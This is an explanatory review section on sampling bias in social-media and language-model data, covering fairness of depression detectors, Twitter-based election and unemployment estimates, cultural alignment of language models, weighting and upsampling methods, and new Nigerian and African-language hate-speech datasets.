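Rai and colleagues built on Aguirre, Harrigian and Dredze's 2021 paper. *Gender and Racial Fairness in Depression Research using Social Media* examined two existing Twitter datasets, CLPsych (950 users) and Multitask (2,800 users). In both, half the users had written that they had a diagnosis of depression and the other half were controls. Men and Hispanic people were underrepresented compared with their estimated shares of US Twitter users with depression. CLPsych's training set had no Hispanic men.

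Aguirre and colleagues trained detectors on each dataset and measured F1, the score from 0 to 1 described in the previous section. They combined Black, Hispanic and Asian users into one category of people of colour because each group was small. On CLPsych, the detectors scored 0.77 for white women and 0.41 for women of colour. On Multitask, men of colour had the lowest score (0.45) and women of colour the highest (0.91). The paper's conclusion that detectors work worse for people of colour in general is therefore too broad. The reversal for women of colour may reflect how few people were in each group.

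They then tested whether a more balanced training set would help. They made one version of Multitask in which the four groups were the same size, and another in which the groups' shares matched estimates based on a national health survey.

| Group | F1, original data | F1, matched to survey | F1, equal groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| White women | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Women of colour | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
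| White men | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Men of colour | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.48 |

Making the groups equal in size and matching them to the survey each cut the gap between white men and men of colour from 0.38 to 0.20. With equal groups, most of that change came from white men's scores, which fell by 0.15, while those of men of colour rose by 0.03. Matching to the survey raised the scores of men of colour by 0.09 but lowered those of the other three groups. Balancing probably meant discarding many users from the larger groups, which left less text to learn from.

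In a separate experiment on CLPsych, Aguirre and colleagues added equal numbers of users from each group to the training data. Error rates were higher for people of colour than for white users even with equal numbers of each. But scores for the smaller groups kept rising after the researchers had used all the members of those groups and could add only users from other groups, so some of what the detector learned from one group helped it with another.

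Aguirre and colleagues used software to infer the users' race and gender from the words in their tweets. In tests, it was about 82% accurate for race and 83% for gender. They kept only the users whose predictions had the highest confidence scores, which may have favoured people who write in ways typical of their group. Rai and colleagues avoided this problem by asking participants their race. The two studies used different platforms and different measures of illness, but both found groups in which the use of first-person pronouns was not associated with depression. That finding is therefore more secure than either study's accuracy scores.

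### Estimates of health and public opinion

A detector that works better for one group than another can distort estimates of how common an illness is in each. Suppose 10% of people in each of two groups are depressed, and a detector with no false alarms identifies 60% of the cases in one group and 30% in the other. The estimated rates would be 6% and 3%, and a health agency might conclude that the second group needed less help. Aguirre and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Silvio Amir and colleagues whose Twitter-based estimates showed more depression among Black and Hispanic people than among white people. One national survey had found no racial difference, and another had found more depression among white people. The surveys may be wrong too, but the disagreement shows the risk of using such a detector without checking it on each group.

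Elections provide a firmer check because officials count the votes. *A meta-analysis of state-of-the-art electoral prediction from Twitter data* (Gayo-Avello, 2012) reviews early attempts to predict elections from tweets, including Gayo-Avello's own failed prediction of the 2008 US presidential election. Gayo-Avello collected tweets that named the candidates, grouped the users by county, and inferred each user's vote from lists of positive and negative words. The average error was 13.1 percentage points. Assuming that each state would vote as it had at the previous election would have given an error of 5.9 points. The method also predicted that Barack Obama would win Texas, which John McCain won.

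The sample was too young, but that explained little of the error. Gayo-Avello found the ages of about 2,500 users by matching their names and counties to public records, and weighted their tweets by each age group's turnout in 2004. This reduced the error only to 11.6 points. A larger problem was that the word lists misjudged the two candidates' supporters at different rates. Gayo-Avello checked the inferred votes against tweets in which people declared their vote on election day. Of the people classified as Obama voters, 88.8% had declared for Obama, but only 17.7% of those classified as McCain voters had declared for McCain. Part of this difference probably arose because few of the people who declared a vote chose McCain. Still, the errors were too uneven to cancel out in a large sample, as researchers who used word lists had hoped they would.

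Some early studies did report success. In one, each German party's share of tweets about the parties came within an average of 1.65 points of its share of the 2009 vote. Other researchers later showed that the prediction failed if they counted every party that ran. Gayo-Avello also points out that all the studies in the review appeared after the elections they claimed to predict, when it was easy to choose the dates and parties that gave a good result.

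*Can social media reliably estimate unemployment?* (Lee, Tonneau and colleagues, 2025) used tweets by 31.5 million US-based users from 2020 to 2022 to estimate how many Americans filed new claims for unemployment benefits each week. Earlier researchers had searched for set phrases such as "I just lost my job". Lee and colleagues instead trained a model on 8,838 labelled tweets, and at each step had people label the tweets whose classification was least certain. The model found 76.5% of the tweets in which people disclosed that they were unemployed, compared with 29.3% for the set phrases, and with equally few false alarms, because it also recognised slang and misspellings such as "needa job".

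The model recognised more of the ways people say they are unemployed, which made the sample more representative. It identified nearly 13 times as many unemployed users as searching for phrases did, and the distribution of those users across the states was closer to official figures. People under 20 were still over-represented, so Lee and colleagues weighted users by their inferred age, gender and state (a technique covered in the next section). This brought their estimates of unemployment claims closer to the real number.

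They then added the Twitter estimates to a forecast based on past claims and professional forecasters' predictions. This made the forecast more accurate, both in stable periods and during the pandemic. Science 2.0's *Social media is a faster source for unemployment data than government* reports that the combined forecast cut errors by 54.3% compared with the professionals' consensus.

Unemployment is easier to estimate than voting intentions because people often say outright that they have lost a job, whereas researchers using a word list have to infer a vote from tone. The government also publishes the number of unemployment claims every week, so a forecasting model can be trained to correct a steady bias. If Twitter users always report job losses at half the true rate, the model can double the figure without anyone knowing why it is low. This correction fails if the bias suddenly changes,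 as it could when many users leave a platform. The study ended in December 2022, before X restricted access to its data.

Newer software has also improved election estimates. For *PoSSUM*, Cerina (2025) used GPT-4o in October 2024 to guess the demographics and voting intentions of 1,054 X users from their profiles and recent posts. After weighting, the poll predicted the right winner in 50 of 51 contests (the states and Washington DC). However, assuming that each would vote as in 2020 would have given 45 correct winners, and GPT-4o's instructions included each state's 2020 results. The poll did pick up most of the shift since 2020, and Cerina published it before the vote. The study covers only one election, in a country with unusually detailed data for weighting.

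### Language models as stand-ins for people

Cerina's model read posts by real people. Other researchers have asked language models survey questions without showing them anyone's posts, to see whose views the answers resemble. In 2023, Esin Durmus and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic gave one of the company's models 2,556 multiple-choice questions from two international surveys, Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and the World Values Survey. For each question they compared the probabilities that the model gave to the possible answers (*P*) with the shares of people in a country who chose them (*Q*):

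similarity = 1 − √(½*D*(*P*‖*M*) + ½*D*(*Q*‖*M*)).

*M* is the average of *P* and *Q*, and *D* measures how far one distribution is from another. The score is 1 if the two distributions are identical and 0 if they don't overlap. The overall score is the average over all the questions.

The model's answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Asking it to answer as someone from a particular country moved its answers closer to those of people there, though the new answers sometimes reflected stereotypes. Translating the questions into another language did not reliably move its answers closer to those of people who speak that language.

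In 2023, Mohammad Atari and colleagues similarly compared answers from OpenAI's GPT with those of people in 65 countries in the World Values Survey. The more a country's values differed from those of the United States, the less GPT's answers resembled those of people there (a correlation of −0.70).

In *Multilingual != Multicultural* (2025), Jonathan Rystrøm and colleagues compared responses from Google's Gemma models and successive OpenAI models with World Values Survey data in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese. Gemma models that handled a language better also tended to match its speakers' opinions better, but the OpenAI models did not show this pattern. Ariba Khan and colleagues questioned this method in *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), finding that models' apparent cultural leanings changed with the format of the questions and that agreement with a culture on some issues did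 not predict agreement on others. A single average similarity score can therefore be misleading. Developers have since replaced the models in both studies.

The scoring formula can also mislead. If a model assigns 100% probability to "yes", its similarity to a country split evenly between "yes" and "no" is only 0.44, even though half the people there answered "yes". A model that puts all its probability on one answer to each question will tend to score as more similar to countries where most people agree with one another.

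### Training text or later tuning

Comparisons between countries can show whose answers a model's answers resemble, but not why. A resemblance to American answers, for example, could arise because the United States supplies much of the English text online, or because many of the companies that build the models and write the rules for their behaviour are based there. Studies of posts face the same difficulty. *MATCHA* (2026), which compares Chinese posts about mental disorders with posts from other platforms, found larger differences between platforms and languages than between disorders. The paper cautions that it can't separate the effect of culture from those of platform, language and sampling.

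Skewed training text and preference tuning, the later training on human feedback, could each explain the American tilt. Ziems and colleagues note that annotators' social positions influence the values a model learns during tuning. Comparing a model before and after tuning isolates the effect of tuning, because the pretraining text stays the same. Michael Ryan and colleagues made this comparison for several open models in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (2024) and found that tuning could move models closer to American opinions relative to those of some other countries.

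Tuning can also change which Americans a model's answers resemble. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Shibani Santurkar and colleagues compared nine models with US opinion polls. Models trained only to predict text gave answers closer to those of people with lower incomes and moderate politics. OpenAI's tuned models gave answers closer to those of liberal, richer and better-educated people. This comparison isolates the effect of tuning less well, since the models also differed in other ways.

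Shangbin Feng and colleagues tested the other explanation in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Biases* (2023). They continued training copies of the same small models on left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning text from news sites and Reddit. The models' answers to political questions generally shifted towards the political leaning of the text. They then trained the copies on identical hate-speech examples. The left-leaning copies were better at recognising hatred of minorities, and the right-leaning ones at recognising hatred of groups such as white people and Christians. Since only the added text differed, it must have caused these changes.

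Training text and preference tuning can each shift a model's answers, but these experiments don't show how much either contributes to the tilt toward American opinions. Feng and colleagues varied the political leaning of the training text but not its writers' country, and they used small models from 2019 that had no preference tuning. A developer can't infer from their results whether adding Nigerian text would bring a current chatbot's answers closer to Nigerians' opinions, or whether later tuning would undo the change.

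## Trials of reweighting and resampling

A researcher who knows that a dataset has too few older people or too little Swahili can partly correct for it without collecting new data. To estimate the share of voters who support a policy, for example, the researcher can count each member of the scarce group more heavily. When training a program, the researcher can change how often it trains on each group's text. Both corrections depend on how well the people already in the dataset represent those who are missing.

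### Weighting a sample to match a population

Post-stratification, a standard method in opinion polling, gives each person in a sample a weight:

weight = group's share of the population ÷ group's share of the sample.

Suppose half of a population is under 40 and half is over 40, but a sample of 1,000 Twitter users has 900 people under 40 and 100 over 40. If 60% of the younger users and 30% of the older ones support a policy, the raw estimate of support is 57% (0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 30%). Weighting counts each younger user as 0.56 of a person (0.5 ÷ 0.9) and each older user as 5 people (0.5 ÷ 0.1). This lowers the estimate to 45%, the same as a balanced sample with the same opinions would give.

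Weighting makes the estimate less precise, because half of it now rests on 100 people. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted people who would give about the same precision:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² ÷ (sum of squared weights).

Here the weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to about 2,778, so the effective sample size is 1,000² ÷ 2,778, or 360. The 95% margin of error grows from about 3 points to about 5. The larger margin is acceptable if the raw estimate is 12 points off, but not if it is only 1 point off.

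Weighting assumes that the sampled members of a group resemble the unsampled ones. People over 40 who joined Twitter may think differently from those who didn't. If 50% of all people over 40 supported the policy, instead of the 30% in the sample, support in the whole population would be 55%. The unweighted estimate would then be 2 points too high, while the weighted estimate would be 10 points too low.

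A group with no members in the sample can't have a weight, because the formula would divide by zero and there are no answers to multiply. The researcher can merge the group with a similar one, for instance letting people in their fifties stand in for people over 65, but that is a guess about the missing people. Empty groups turn up even in large samples. Alizadeh and colleagues sorted samples of 10,000 American Twitter users by state, gender and four age bands, and found that between 7 and 11 states had nobody in at least one group, depending on how the users had been collected.

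Each extra characteristic multiplies the number of groups, and a census may not publish figures for every combination. A common solution is raking, in which the researcher adjusts the weights until the sample's ages match the population's, then adjusts them to match its education levels, which disturbs the ages slightly, and repeats both steps until both match. Ribeiro, Benevenuto and Zagheni (2020), in *How Biased is the Population of Facebook Users?*, calculated ready-made correction factors for American Facebook users by comparing census figures with the audience sizes that Facebook quotes to advertisers.

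### Guessing who belongs to which group

Pollsters ask people their age, but researchers who collect tweets usually have to infer it, and their errors affect the weights. If software assigned 90% of each age group correctly in the same sample of 1,000, it would label 180 users as over 40, including 90 of the 100 who are and 90 of the 900 who are not. Half of that group would be young, so its support for the policy would appear to be 45% instead of 30%. The weighted estimate would be 52.3%, so weighting would remove less than half of the 12-point error.

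Few programs do that well on anything except gender. In *Using county demographics to infer attributes of Twitter users* (Mohammady and Culotta, 2014), annotators tried to classify 1,000 random American profiles by race from each user's picture, self-description and tweets, and could not decide on 230 of them. On the other 770, matching surnames to census data was right only 45% of the time, mostly because few users gave a surname on the list and the method counted everyone else as white. A program that learned from the tweets and racial make-up of whole counties was right 82% of the time. Both figures exclude the 230 undecided users, who are probably the hardest for software to classify too.

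Accuracy also depends on how researchers find their test users. Mohammady and Culotta collected a second set of users by searching profiles for words such as "Latino" and "Chinese". Asian users made up 19% of this set, compared with 3% of the random one. A program trained on random users correctly classified 82% of other random users, but only 55% of those found by keyword. Inferring people's race without asking them also raises privacy objections, however accurate the software is.

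*Demographic Inference and Representative Population Estimates from Multilingual Social Media Data* (Wang, Hale and colleagues, 2019) introduces M3, a program that infers age, gender and whether an account belongs to an organisation. It works in 32 languages and uses only the account's names, self-description and picture. Leaving out the tweets is a sensible precaution because researchers often want to study them, and weights based on people's wording could distort the results.

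On 4,732 profiles labelled by crowdworkers, M3 had an F1 score of 0.92 for gender but only 0.43 for age, which was divided into four bands. The crowdworkers also often disagreed about age. M3's age score ranged from 0.28 for Bosnian to 0.73 for Slovenian and Welsh, although these scores are quite uncertain because each language was tested on at most 200 profiles. Weights based on M3's age estimates would therefore correct some countries' samples much better than others'.

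### Learning each group's chance of inclusion

Wang and colleagues used M3 to estimate inclusion probabilities, meaning the chance that a person of a given age and gender appears in the Twitter sample. If 4% of a region's young men appear in it and 0.5% of its older women, each young man stands for 25 people and each older woman for 200. The region's population is then

population = sum over groups of (users in the group ÷ the group's inclusion probability).

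Wang and colleagues estimated the probability that people in different demographic groups were on Twitter. Using data on 3.2 million Twitter users, they found the probabilities that best reproduced the census populations of small regions in 30 European countries. They then predicted each region's population from a model fitted to the other regions.

Without demographic information, the predictions were off by an average of 88%. Adding either age or gender cut the error to about 60%, and adding both cut it to 54%. The best model had an error of 33%. It also used census counts for each combination of age and gender, and let a group's chance of inclusion vary between regions. Wang and colleagues warn that part of this last gain may come from using logarithms, which the other models did not.

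The learned probabilities worked poorly for new countries. When the researchers left out a whole country instead of one region, the best model's error rose to 81%. That is discouraging for anyone hoping to use European figures to correct a sample from a country with no recent census.

These tests also check only whether the method can count people. The method could recover the number of older women in a region perfectly even if the few who tweet are unlike the rest. To test whether weighting makes conclusions more accurate, researchers need an independently measured outcome, such as the rate of an illness.

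### Two trials on county health

*Reducing Sampling Bias in Social Media Data for County Health Inference* (Culotta, 2014) tested reweighting on 4.31 million geotagged tweets by 1.46 million users in the 100 most populous US counties. For each county, Culotta calculated the share of users who wrote words from each of 80 categories, such as sleep or positive emotion. He trained a model on 80 counties to predict 27 health-related statistics, including obesity and teenage births, from these shares, and tested it on the other 20. He then used software to infer users' gender or race and weighted the users for whom it could do so. If a county is 60% female but only 30% of its Twitter users appear to be women, each woman counts twice.

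Weighting reduced the error for 20 of the 27 statistics, and by 4.3% on average. The first figure is easy to confuse with a result in an earlier paper by Culotta from the same year, where adding Twitter data to a model based on a county's demographics, without any weighting, also reduced the error for 20 of 27 statistics.

An average gain of 4.3% is too modest to support Culotta's conclusion that weighting can "greatly improve" estimates. Many of the 27 statistics rise and fall together, as obesity and diabetes do, so 20 improvements are weaker evidence than 20 independent ones would be. The weights were also doubtful. Software could infer a gender for only 48% of users and a race for 32%. The estimated share of women in each county had almost no correlation with the census figure (0.02), though that figure barely varies between counties. Some of the weights may have corrected imbalances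 that the software's wrong guesses had created.

In a larger trial, standard weighting usually made predictions worse. Giorgi, Lynn and colleagues (2021), in *Correcting Sociodemographic Selection Biases for Population Prediction from Social Media*, used tweets by 6.06 million users in 2,041 counties to predict deaths from heart disease, suicides, life satisfaction and the share of adults in poor or fair health. They inferred each user's age, gender, income and education from their language. Without weights, the correlation between predicted and actual values averaged 0.640 over the four outcomes. The table gives the average correlation with standard weighting and with two of the fixes they tried.

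| Weighted by | Standard weights | After stretching the guesses | After also merging groups of under 50 users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.487 | 0.587 | 0.624 |
| Gender | 0.641 | 0.639 | 0.639 |
| Income | 0.599 | 0.625 | 0.674 |
| Education | 0.648 | 0.648 | 0.648 |
| All four, by raking | 0.541 | 0.588 | 0.634 |

Giorgi and colleagues traced the damage to two causes. Programs that estimate a number such as age tend to produce values too close to the average of their training data. Their program estimated the median age of Twitter users in a typical county at 22, whereas Pew's national surveys implied about 29. It therefore identified too few older users, and those it did identify were given too much weight. The first correction stretched the age estimates until their national distribution matched Pew's, while keeping the users in the same order.

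The other cause was sparse groups, because the researchers used 11 age bands and some counties had only 100 users. If one user in 100 is over 65 but 20% of the county's residents are, that user gets a weight of 20, and one person's vocabulary makes up a fifth of the county's estimate. Merging neighbouring bands until each has at least 50 users prevents this, but a county with 100 users then has at most two bands.

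A third repair, smoothing, adds *k* imaginary users to the county, distributed as the census says residents are. The group's share of the sample becomes

(users in the group + *k* × population share) ÷ (all users + *k*).

With *k* = 10, the share of people over 65 in the example rises from 1% to 2.7% (3 ÷ 110), and the weight drops from 20 to about 7. Smoothing leaves some of the imbalance in place to make estimates steadier. It also gives an empty group a finite weight, but this has no effect because the group has no members in the sample.

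With all three repairs and weights for income alone, the average correlation reached 0.677. Giorgi and colleagues report that their recommended settings raised the share of variation explained by 17.8% on average, but most of that comes from life satisfaction, where the increase was 53%, compared with 4% to 9% for the other three outcomes. They chose the settings that worked best on these same four outcomes, so the gains on a new outcome would probably be smaller. Even after the repairs in the table, weighting by age gave worse predictions than no weighting, although age was one of the sample's largest imbalances.

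The results of the two trials conflict less than they seem to. Culotta had an average of 14,500 users per county and weighted by two simple divisions, so no group was likely to be tiny. Giorgi and colleagues got similar results when they weighted by gender or education, each of which also had only two categories. In their trial, weighting did the most harm when they split small samples into many groups.

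Neither trial shows how well weighting works for an ordinary poll. A model fitted to official figures, like the unemployment forecast described earlier, can correct a steady bias by itself, and weights then mainly add noise. An estimate of public opinion has no such correction, so an unbalanced sample distorts it more, and weighting can help more.

### Discarding and repeating training text

The simplest way to balance a training set is downsampling, which discards text from the larger group. This wastes a lot of data when the imbalance is severe. With 95,000 texts from one group and 5,000 from another, equal shares would mean discarding 90,000 texts, or 90% of the data. The likely result is what happened with Aguirre and colleagues' depression detectors, where balancing the groups narrowed the performance gap mainly by making predictions worse for white men.

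Upsampling repeats the smaller group's text instead. Developers of multilingual models usually raise each language's amount of text, *n*, to a power α between 0 and 1:

share of training = *n*^α ÷ (sum of *n*^α over all languages).

At α = 1, each language keeps its natural share, and at α = 0 all languages get equal shares. Suppose one language has 99% of the text and another has 1%. With α = 0.3, the larger language's amount becomes 99^0.3, or about 3.97, and the smaller one's stays at 1. The smaller language's share is then 1 ÷ 4.97, or about 20%. (Papers often give the "temperature", which is 1 ÷ α.)

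Developers can choose a much gentler setting. *Equity with Efficiency* (2026) describes a text collection for Southeast Asian languages in which English would have made up 94.3% of the training text. A temperature of 1.21, or α of about 0.83, reduced that to 89.7%, the English share in Meta's Llama 2, and nearly doubled the combined share of the other languages, from 5.7% to 10.3%.

Upsampling does not create new text. If the total length of training stays the same in the 99-to-1 example, the model goes through everything in the smaller language about 20 times. Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, fitted a formula for how quickly repetition loses its value, based on 774 training runs. If a language has *U* words of distinct text and the model trains on *D* words in total, counting repeats, the training is worth as much as

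*U* × [1 + (1 − e^(−λ(*D*/*U* − 1))) ÷ λ]

words of new text. A larger λ means that repeats lose their value faster. If λ were 0.5, a figure chosen only for illustration, 20 passes through a text would be worth about three times as much new text as the original amount, and further passes would add almost nothing.

Too much repetition can also do harm, because the model starts to memorise the text instead of learning the language. *Mix, Don't Tune* (2026) measured the best number of passes over the text for models trained only on Arabic. For a model with 1.43 billion parameters, it was 24 with 25 million tokens of Arabic and 8 with 2 billion. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) found the same pattern when scarce text in German, French or Swahili was mixed with a larger general source. The best number of passes also rose with the total length of training.

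The exponent formula doesn't account for any of this, because it depends only on how much text each language has relative to the others. Twenty passes might suit a language with 25 million tokens but be far too many for one with 2 billion. An alternative, UniMax, limits the number of passes and divides the remaining training equally among the larger languages. With a limit of four passes, the smaller language in the example would get 4% of the training instead of 20%.

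### Competition between languages in one model

Giving one language more of a fixed amount of training leaves less for the others. *Gamayun's Path to Multilingual Mastery* (2025) compared models trained with an α of about 0.7 and an α of 0.3, using perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. The lower α, which upsamples languages with less text more strongly, improved perplexity from 3.55 to 3.22 for the language with the least text and also improved it for both middle-sized languages. Perplexity worsened for all four languages with the most text, in one case from 7.47 to 8.42.

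Languages may also compete for a model's capacity. Because they all share the same parameters, an adjustment that improves predictions in one language may worsen them in another. *Multilingual Fine-Tuning via Localized Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2026) attributes interference between languages to such conflicts. Researchers call the resulting loss of quality as a model covers more languages the "curse of multilinguality".

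Longpre and colleagues found that adding languages to a model does lower its quality, but only mildly. They estimate that a developer who wants to cover four times as many languages without losing quality needs 2.74 times as much training text in total and a model 1.4 times as large. Each language then needs 32% less text than before, because training on one language also improves results in others.

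Training a model on two languages together helps some pairs much more than others. Longpre and colleagues estimated this effect for 30 languages by comparing models trained on two languages with models trained on one. Languages with the same script interfered less on average, and pairs such as Spanish and Catalan benefited clearly. English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of the 30 languages, while none of the languages tested helped Urdu or Pashto. A developer who upsamples a language with little data might therefore do better to add text in a related language than to repeat the same text, but this option isn't available for every language.

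In *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025) tested whether training on more English makes a model worse at other languages. When they fixed the total training text at 100 billion tokens, predictions in the other 29 languages stayed about the same until English passed roughly 40% of the text, and then got worse. When they kept 90 billion tokens of the other languages and added English on top, the other languages were largely unaffected, even with English at 60% of the text. At least for the model sizes tested (1.1 and 3 billion parameters), the amount of text in a language seems to matter more than its share.

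Foroutan and colleagues also increased the number of languages from 25 to 400, with English fixed at 40% of the text. When the other languages kept their natural shares, performance in the languages already included stayed stable. When small languages were upsampled, with α at about 0.3, performance declined. The researchers blame low-quality text in the smallest languages, which upsampling repeats. This explanation fits the audits that found wrong languages and unusable text in many small corpora. But the results are averages over groups of languages, so some of the small languages that upsampling is meant to help could still have improved.

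When Foroutan and colleagues trained models on 25 languages, English benchmark scores averaged 50.1% with natural shares and 43.2% with upsampling, although both models trained on the same amount of English and predicted English text almost equally well. This gap is hard to explain. They suggest that English benefits from having more German and French in the mix, but that should have improved the predictions too.

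*ÜberWeb* (2026), by the data-curation company DatologyAI, also argues that poor data causes much of the interference. The company trained models on equal amounts of English and one other language, repeating this for 13 languages. Improving only the English text raised scores in 12 of the 13, with an average gain of 3.9% across all 13. Improving both halves, with methods adapted to each language, raised scores by 16.9%. DatologyAI has a commercial interest in this conclusion. Its methods include rewriting text with software as well as filtering it. The tests measure school-style knowledge and reading comprehension, so they can't show whether the filtering removed some speakers' writing more than others'.

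Equal shares may not be the best target even when every language has enough text. *Language Exposure Matters* (2026) trained small models on 100 million tokens of English, Dutch and Chinese. Models given a moderately larger share of any one language did better in all three than models given an equal split, but much of that advantage disappeared when the shares were extremely unequal. Training on the languages together also worked better than training on them one after another. Foroutan and colleagues also found that introducing languages in stages did not improve the final results outside English.

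A model can also be fluent in two languages and fail to carry facts from one to the other. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) found that models trained on two languages keep much of their knowledge separate. In an English–Arabic model with 360 million parameters, randomly replacing words with their translations during training mostly failed to fix this. The problem was smaller in larger models but did not disappear. Upsampling Arabic may therefore improve a model's Arabic without giving Arabic speakers access to what it learned in English.

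### Dialects and groups within a language

Most trials of upsampling concern whole languages, which are fairly easy to label. To upsample a dialect or an age group, developers first have to identify its text, a step prone to the errors of demographic inference. For example, repeating the C4 documents labelled as African American English would mostly repeat text that the native speakers in Deas and colleagues' study found to be mislabelled. Even with perfect labels, upsampling 5,000 posts by 50 people teaches a model more about how those people write but nothing about how the rest of the group does.

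In *Incorporating Dialectal Variability for Socially Equitable Language Identification* (2017), David Jurgens, Yulia Tsvetkov and Dan Jurafsky widened the training data to address the failure of language identifiers to recognise some people's English. They assembled text that included local dialects and posts that mix languages, and used it to train a new identifier that reads text letter by letter. In a test on tweets about health, it recovered substantially more text by under-represented populations than existing identifiers did. The new identifier also differed from the older ones in design, so this comparison can't show how much of the gain came from the wider training data.

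Wang and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of the data by training the same M3 program with and without extra examples. The original profiles were mostly in English. The team added word-by-word translations into the other languages and millions of unlabelled profiles that the program had classified with high confidence. On the test in 32 languages, F1 rose from 0.33 to 0.43 for age and from 0.66 to 0.90 for recognising organisations. On the mostly English test, the score for organisations fell from 0.92 to 0.90. The researchers added both kinds of examples at once, so the gains could have come more from the real profiles than from the translations.

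## Projects that collect new text from missing groups

Reweighting and upsampling reuse text already in a dataset, while other teams have collected new text from people whom earlier datasets missed, especially speakers of African languages. It is often unclear how much the new text helps, because many of these teams test their models only on text they collected in the same way.

### A random sample of Nigerian tweets

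To build the Nigerian hate speech dataset in *NaijaHate*, Tonneau, Quinta de Castro and colleagues (2024) started with Twitter users whose profiles gave a Nigerian location. They collected those users' tweets, looked for other Nigerian accounts mentioned in them, and repeated this until they found no new ones. This gave them 2.2 billion tweets by 2.8 million users, sent between March 2007 and July 2023. About 77% were in English and 7% in Nigerian Pidgin, but only about 1% each were in Hausa and Yoruba. The method misses people who left their location blank, and probably many quiet users whom nobody mentioned.

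The team chose training tweets in two ways. They picked 1,607 using a list of insults and the names of groups that Nigerians often attack, and about a third of these were hateful. They then trained a model on these tweets, had people label 100 more that it rated as likely to be hateful, and retrained it. They repeated this cycle 25 times. For testing, they labelled a separate random sample of 30,000 tweets.

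Only 49 tweets in the random sample (0.16%) were hateful. About 94% of them contained none of the words on the team's list, so a keyword search would have found about three. This is unusually direct evidence of how much keyword searches miss, even when local people help to write the list. Of the hateful tweets found with the model's help, 72.5% contained none of the words, so that method found a much wider range of hate than a keyword search would have.

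Four Nigerians labelled the tweets, two women and two men, one from each of the Hausa, Yoruba, Igbo and Fulani ethnic groups. They earned $12 an hour, above the Nigerian minimum wage. Three of them labelled each tweet, and all three agreed on 90% of tweets.

Finding hateful tweets by random sampling costs far more than finding them by keyword. With annotators paid $12 an hour and an assumed speed of 200 tweets an hour, labeling 30,000 randomly sampled tweets three times each would cost about $5,400, or $110 per hateful tweet found. In the keyword sample, each hateful tweet would cost about 55 cents.

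To test whether Nigerian training data helped, the team trained one language model, XLM-T, on each of four labelled datasets. The table gives its average precision on test posts from the dataset it was trained on and on the random Nigerian tweets.

| Training data | Test posts from the same dataset | Random Nigerian tweets |
|---|---|---|
| American posts | 84.2% | 0.6% |
| Nigerian tweets about Fulani herders | 62.0% | 3.3% |
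| Nigerian tweets from a protest movement and the 2023 election | 70.5% | 1.9% |
| NaijaHate's keyword and model-chosen tweets | 79.0% | 22.5% |

The version trained on American posts had the highest score on text like its training data but barely beat chance on Nigerian tweets. It flagged a common Hausa greeting because one of the words is an antisemitic slur in the United States. The two older Nigerian datasets helped little, probably because each covers a narrow range of hate. NaijaHate's advantage is large, but the same small team labelled its training and test tweets under the same instructions, so some of the gain may come from learning those annotators' judgements. All the scores in the last column depend on only 49 hateful tweets.

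Tonneau and colleagues also tested whether more unlabelled Nigerian text would help. XLM-T, trained on 198 million tweets in many languages, scored 22.5%. A model of the same design trained on 198 million Nigerian tweets scored 33.1%. Using all 2.2 billion tweets raised the score only to 33.7%. However, BERTweet, trained on general English tweets, did just as well (34.0%). A model given extra training on news in Nigerian Pidgin scored 19.1%, no better than the model it was built from (22.1%). For this task, training on tweets seems to matter at least as much as training on Nigerian text. The same may not be true of Hausa or Yoruba, which make up little of the test.

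An average precision of 34% is too low for a platform to delete posts automatically. The team estimated that human reviewers would catch 60% of hateful tweets by checking the 1% of tweets that the model rated most likely to be hateful, or about 9,200 a day in 2023. Checking the top 10% would catch only 76%. The model still did far better than Google's Perspective, a general-purpose tool that scored 4.3% on the same tweets. The detector that scored best on Nigerian tweets in the HateDay study also came from this project.

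### Searching for languages that Twitter did not recognise

Collecting tweets in most African languages was harder because researchers could not request them from Twitter by language. Muhammad, Abdulmumin and colleagues (2025) report that Twitter's API supported only two African languages, Amharic and Tigrinya. Their paper, *AfriHate*, collected hateful and abusive tweets in 15 languages. The earlier *AfriSenti* (2023) contains more than 110,000 tweets in 14 African languages, labelled by tone as positive, negative or neutral.

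They used the earlier project's methods, searching for places, hashtags, account names, abusive words and stopwords, which are very common words such as "the". If a stopword exists in only one language, searching for it returns tweets in that language on any subject. But neighbouring languages share many words, and people in one city may write in several languages. Existing language identifiers were also inaccurate on tweets that mix languages. The team therefore built a new one by training a model first on text in 511 languages and then on labelled African tweets from the AfriSenti work. Annotators flagged any remaining tweets in the wrong language.

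Muhammad and colleagues collected abusive words by asking native speakers for lists and then contacting social-media influencers, who invited their followers to submit words through an anonymous form. This gave a broader vocabulary than a few researchers could have listed, though it still favours people who follow influencers. Some words differ in meaning between regions. "Aboki" means "friend" in northern Nigeria but can be an insult in the south, so searches for such words in Hausa returned mostly harmless tweets. For Hausa and several other languages, the team had annotators pick out likely abuse before the full labelling began.

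Native speakers collected all the Kinyarwanda and Twi tweets by hand, partly from public figures known for abusive posts. Only 180 of the 3,901 Twi tweets (about 5%) are neutral, whereas nearly all ordinary tweets are neutral. A detector trained on the Twi tweets therefore learns from few examples of how most Twi speakers write.

Recruiting was another obstacle because the usual websites for hiring crowdworkers had no annotators for these languages. The team trained native speakers and appointed a native speaker to check the work in each language. Between 3 and 11 people labelled each language's tweets, for more than the minimum wage. The money came from the Lacuna Fund, set up by Google's charitable arm, the Rockefeller Foundation and a Canadian government agency. Agreement between annotators, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.46 for Somali and Tigrinya to 0.81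 for Kinyarwanda and Zulu. *HausaNLP at SemEval-2023 Task 12* (2023) reports that AfriSenti also used native speakers, with three labelling each tweet.

The new labels improved detection. A model trained on all 15 languages together averaged an F1 score of 78 out of 100, compared with 76 for separate models for each language. OpenAI's GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024, scored about 62 with no examples and 71 with 20. Newer models may have narrowed that gap.

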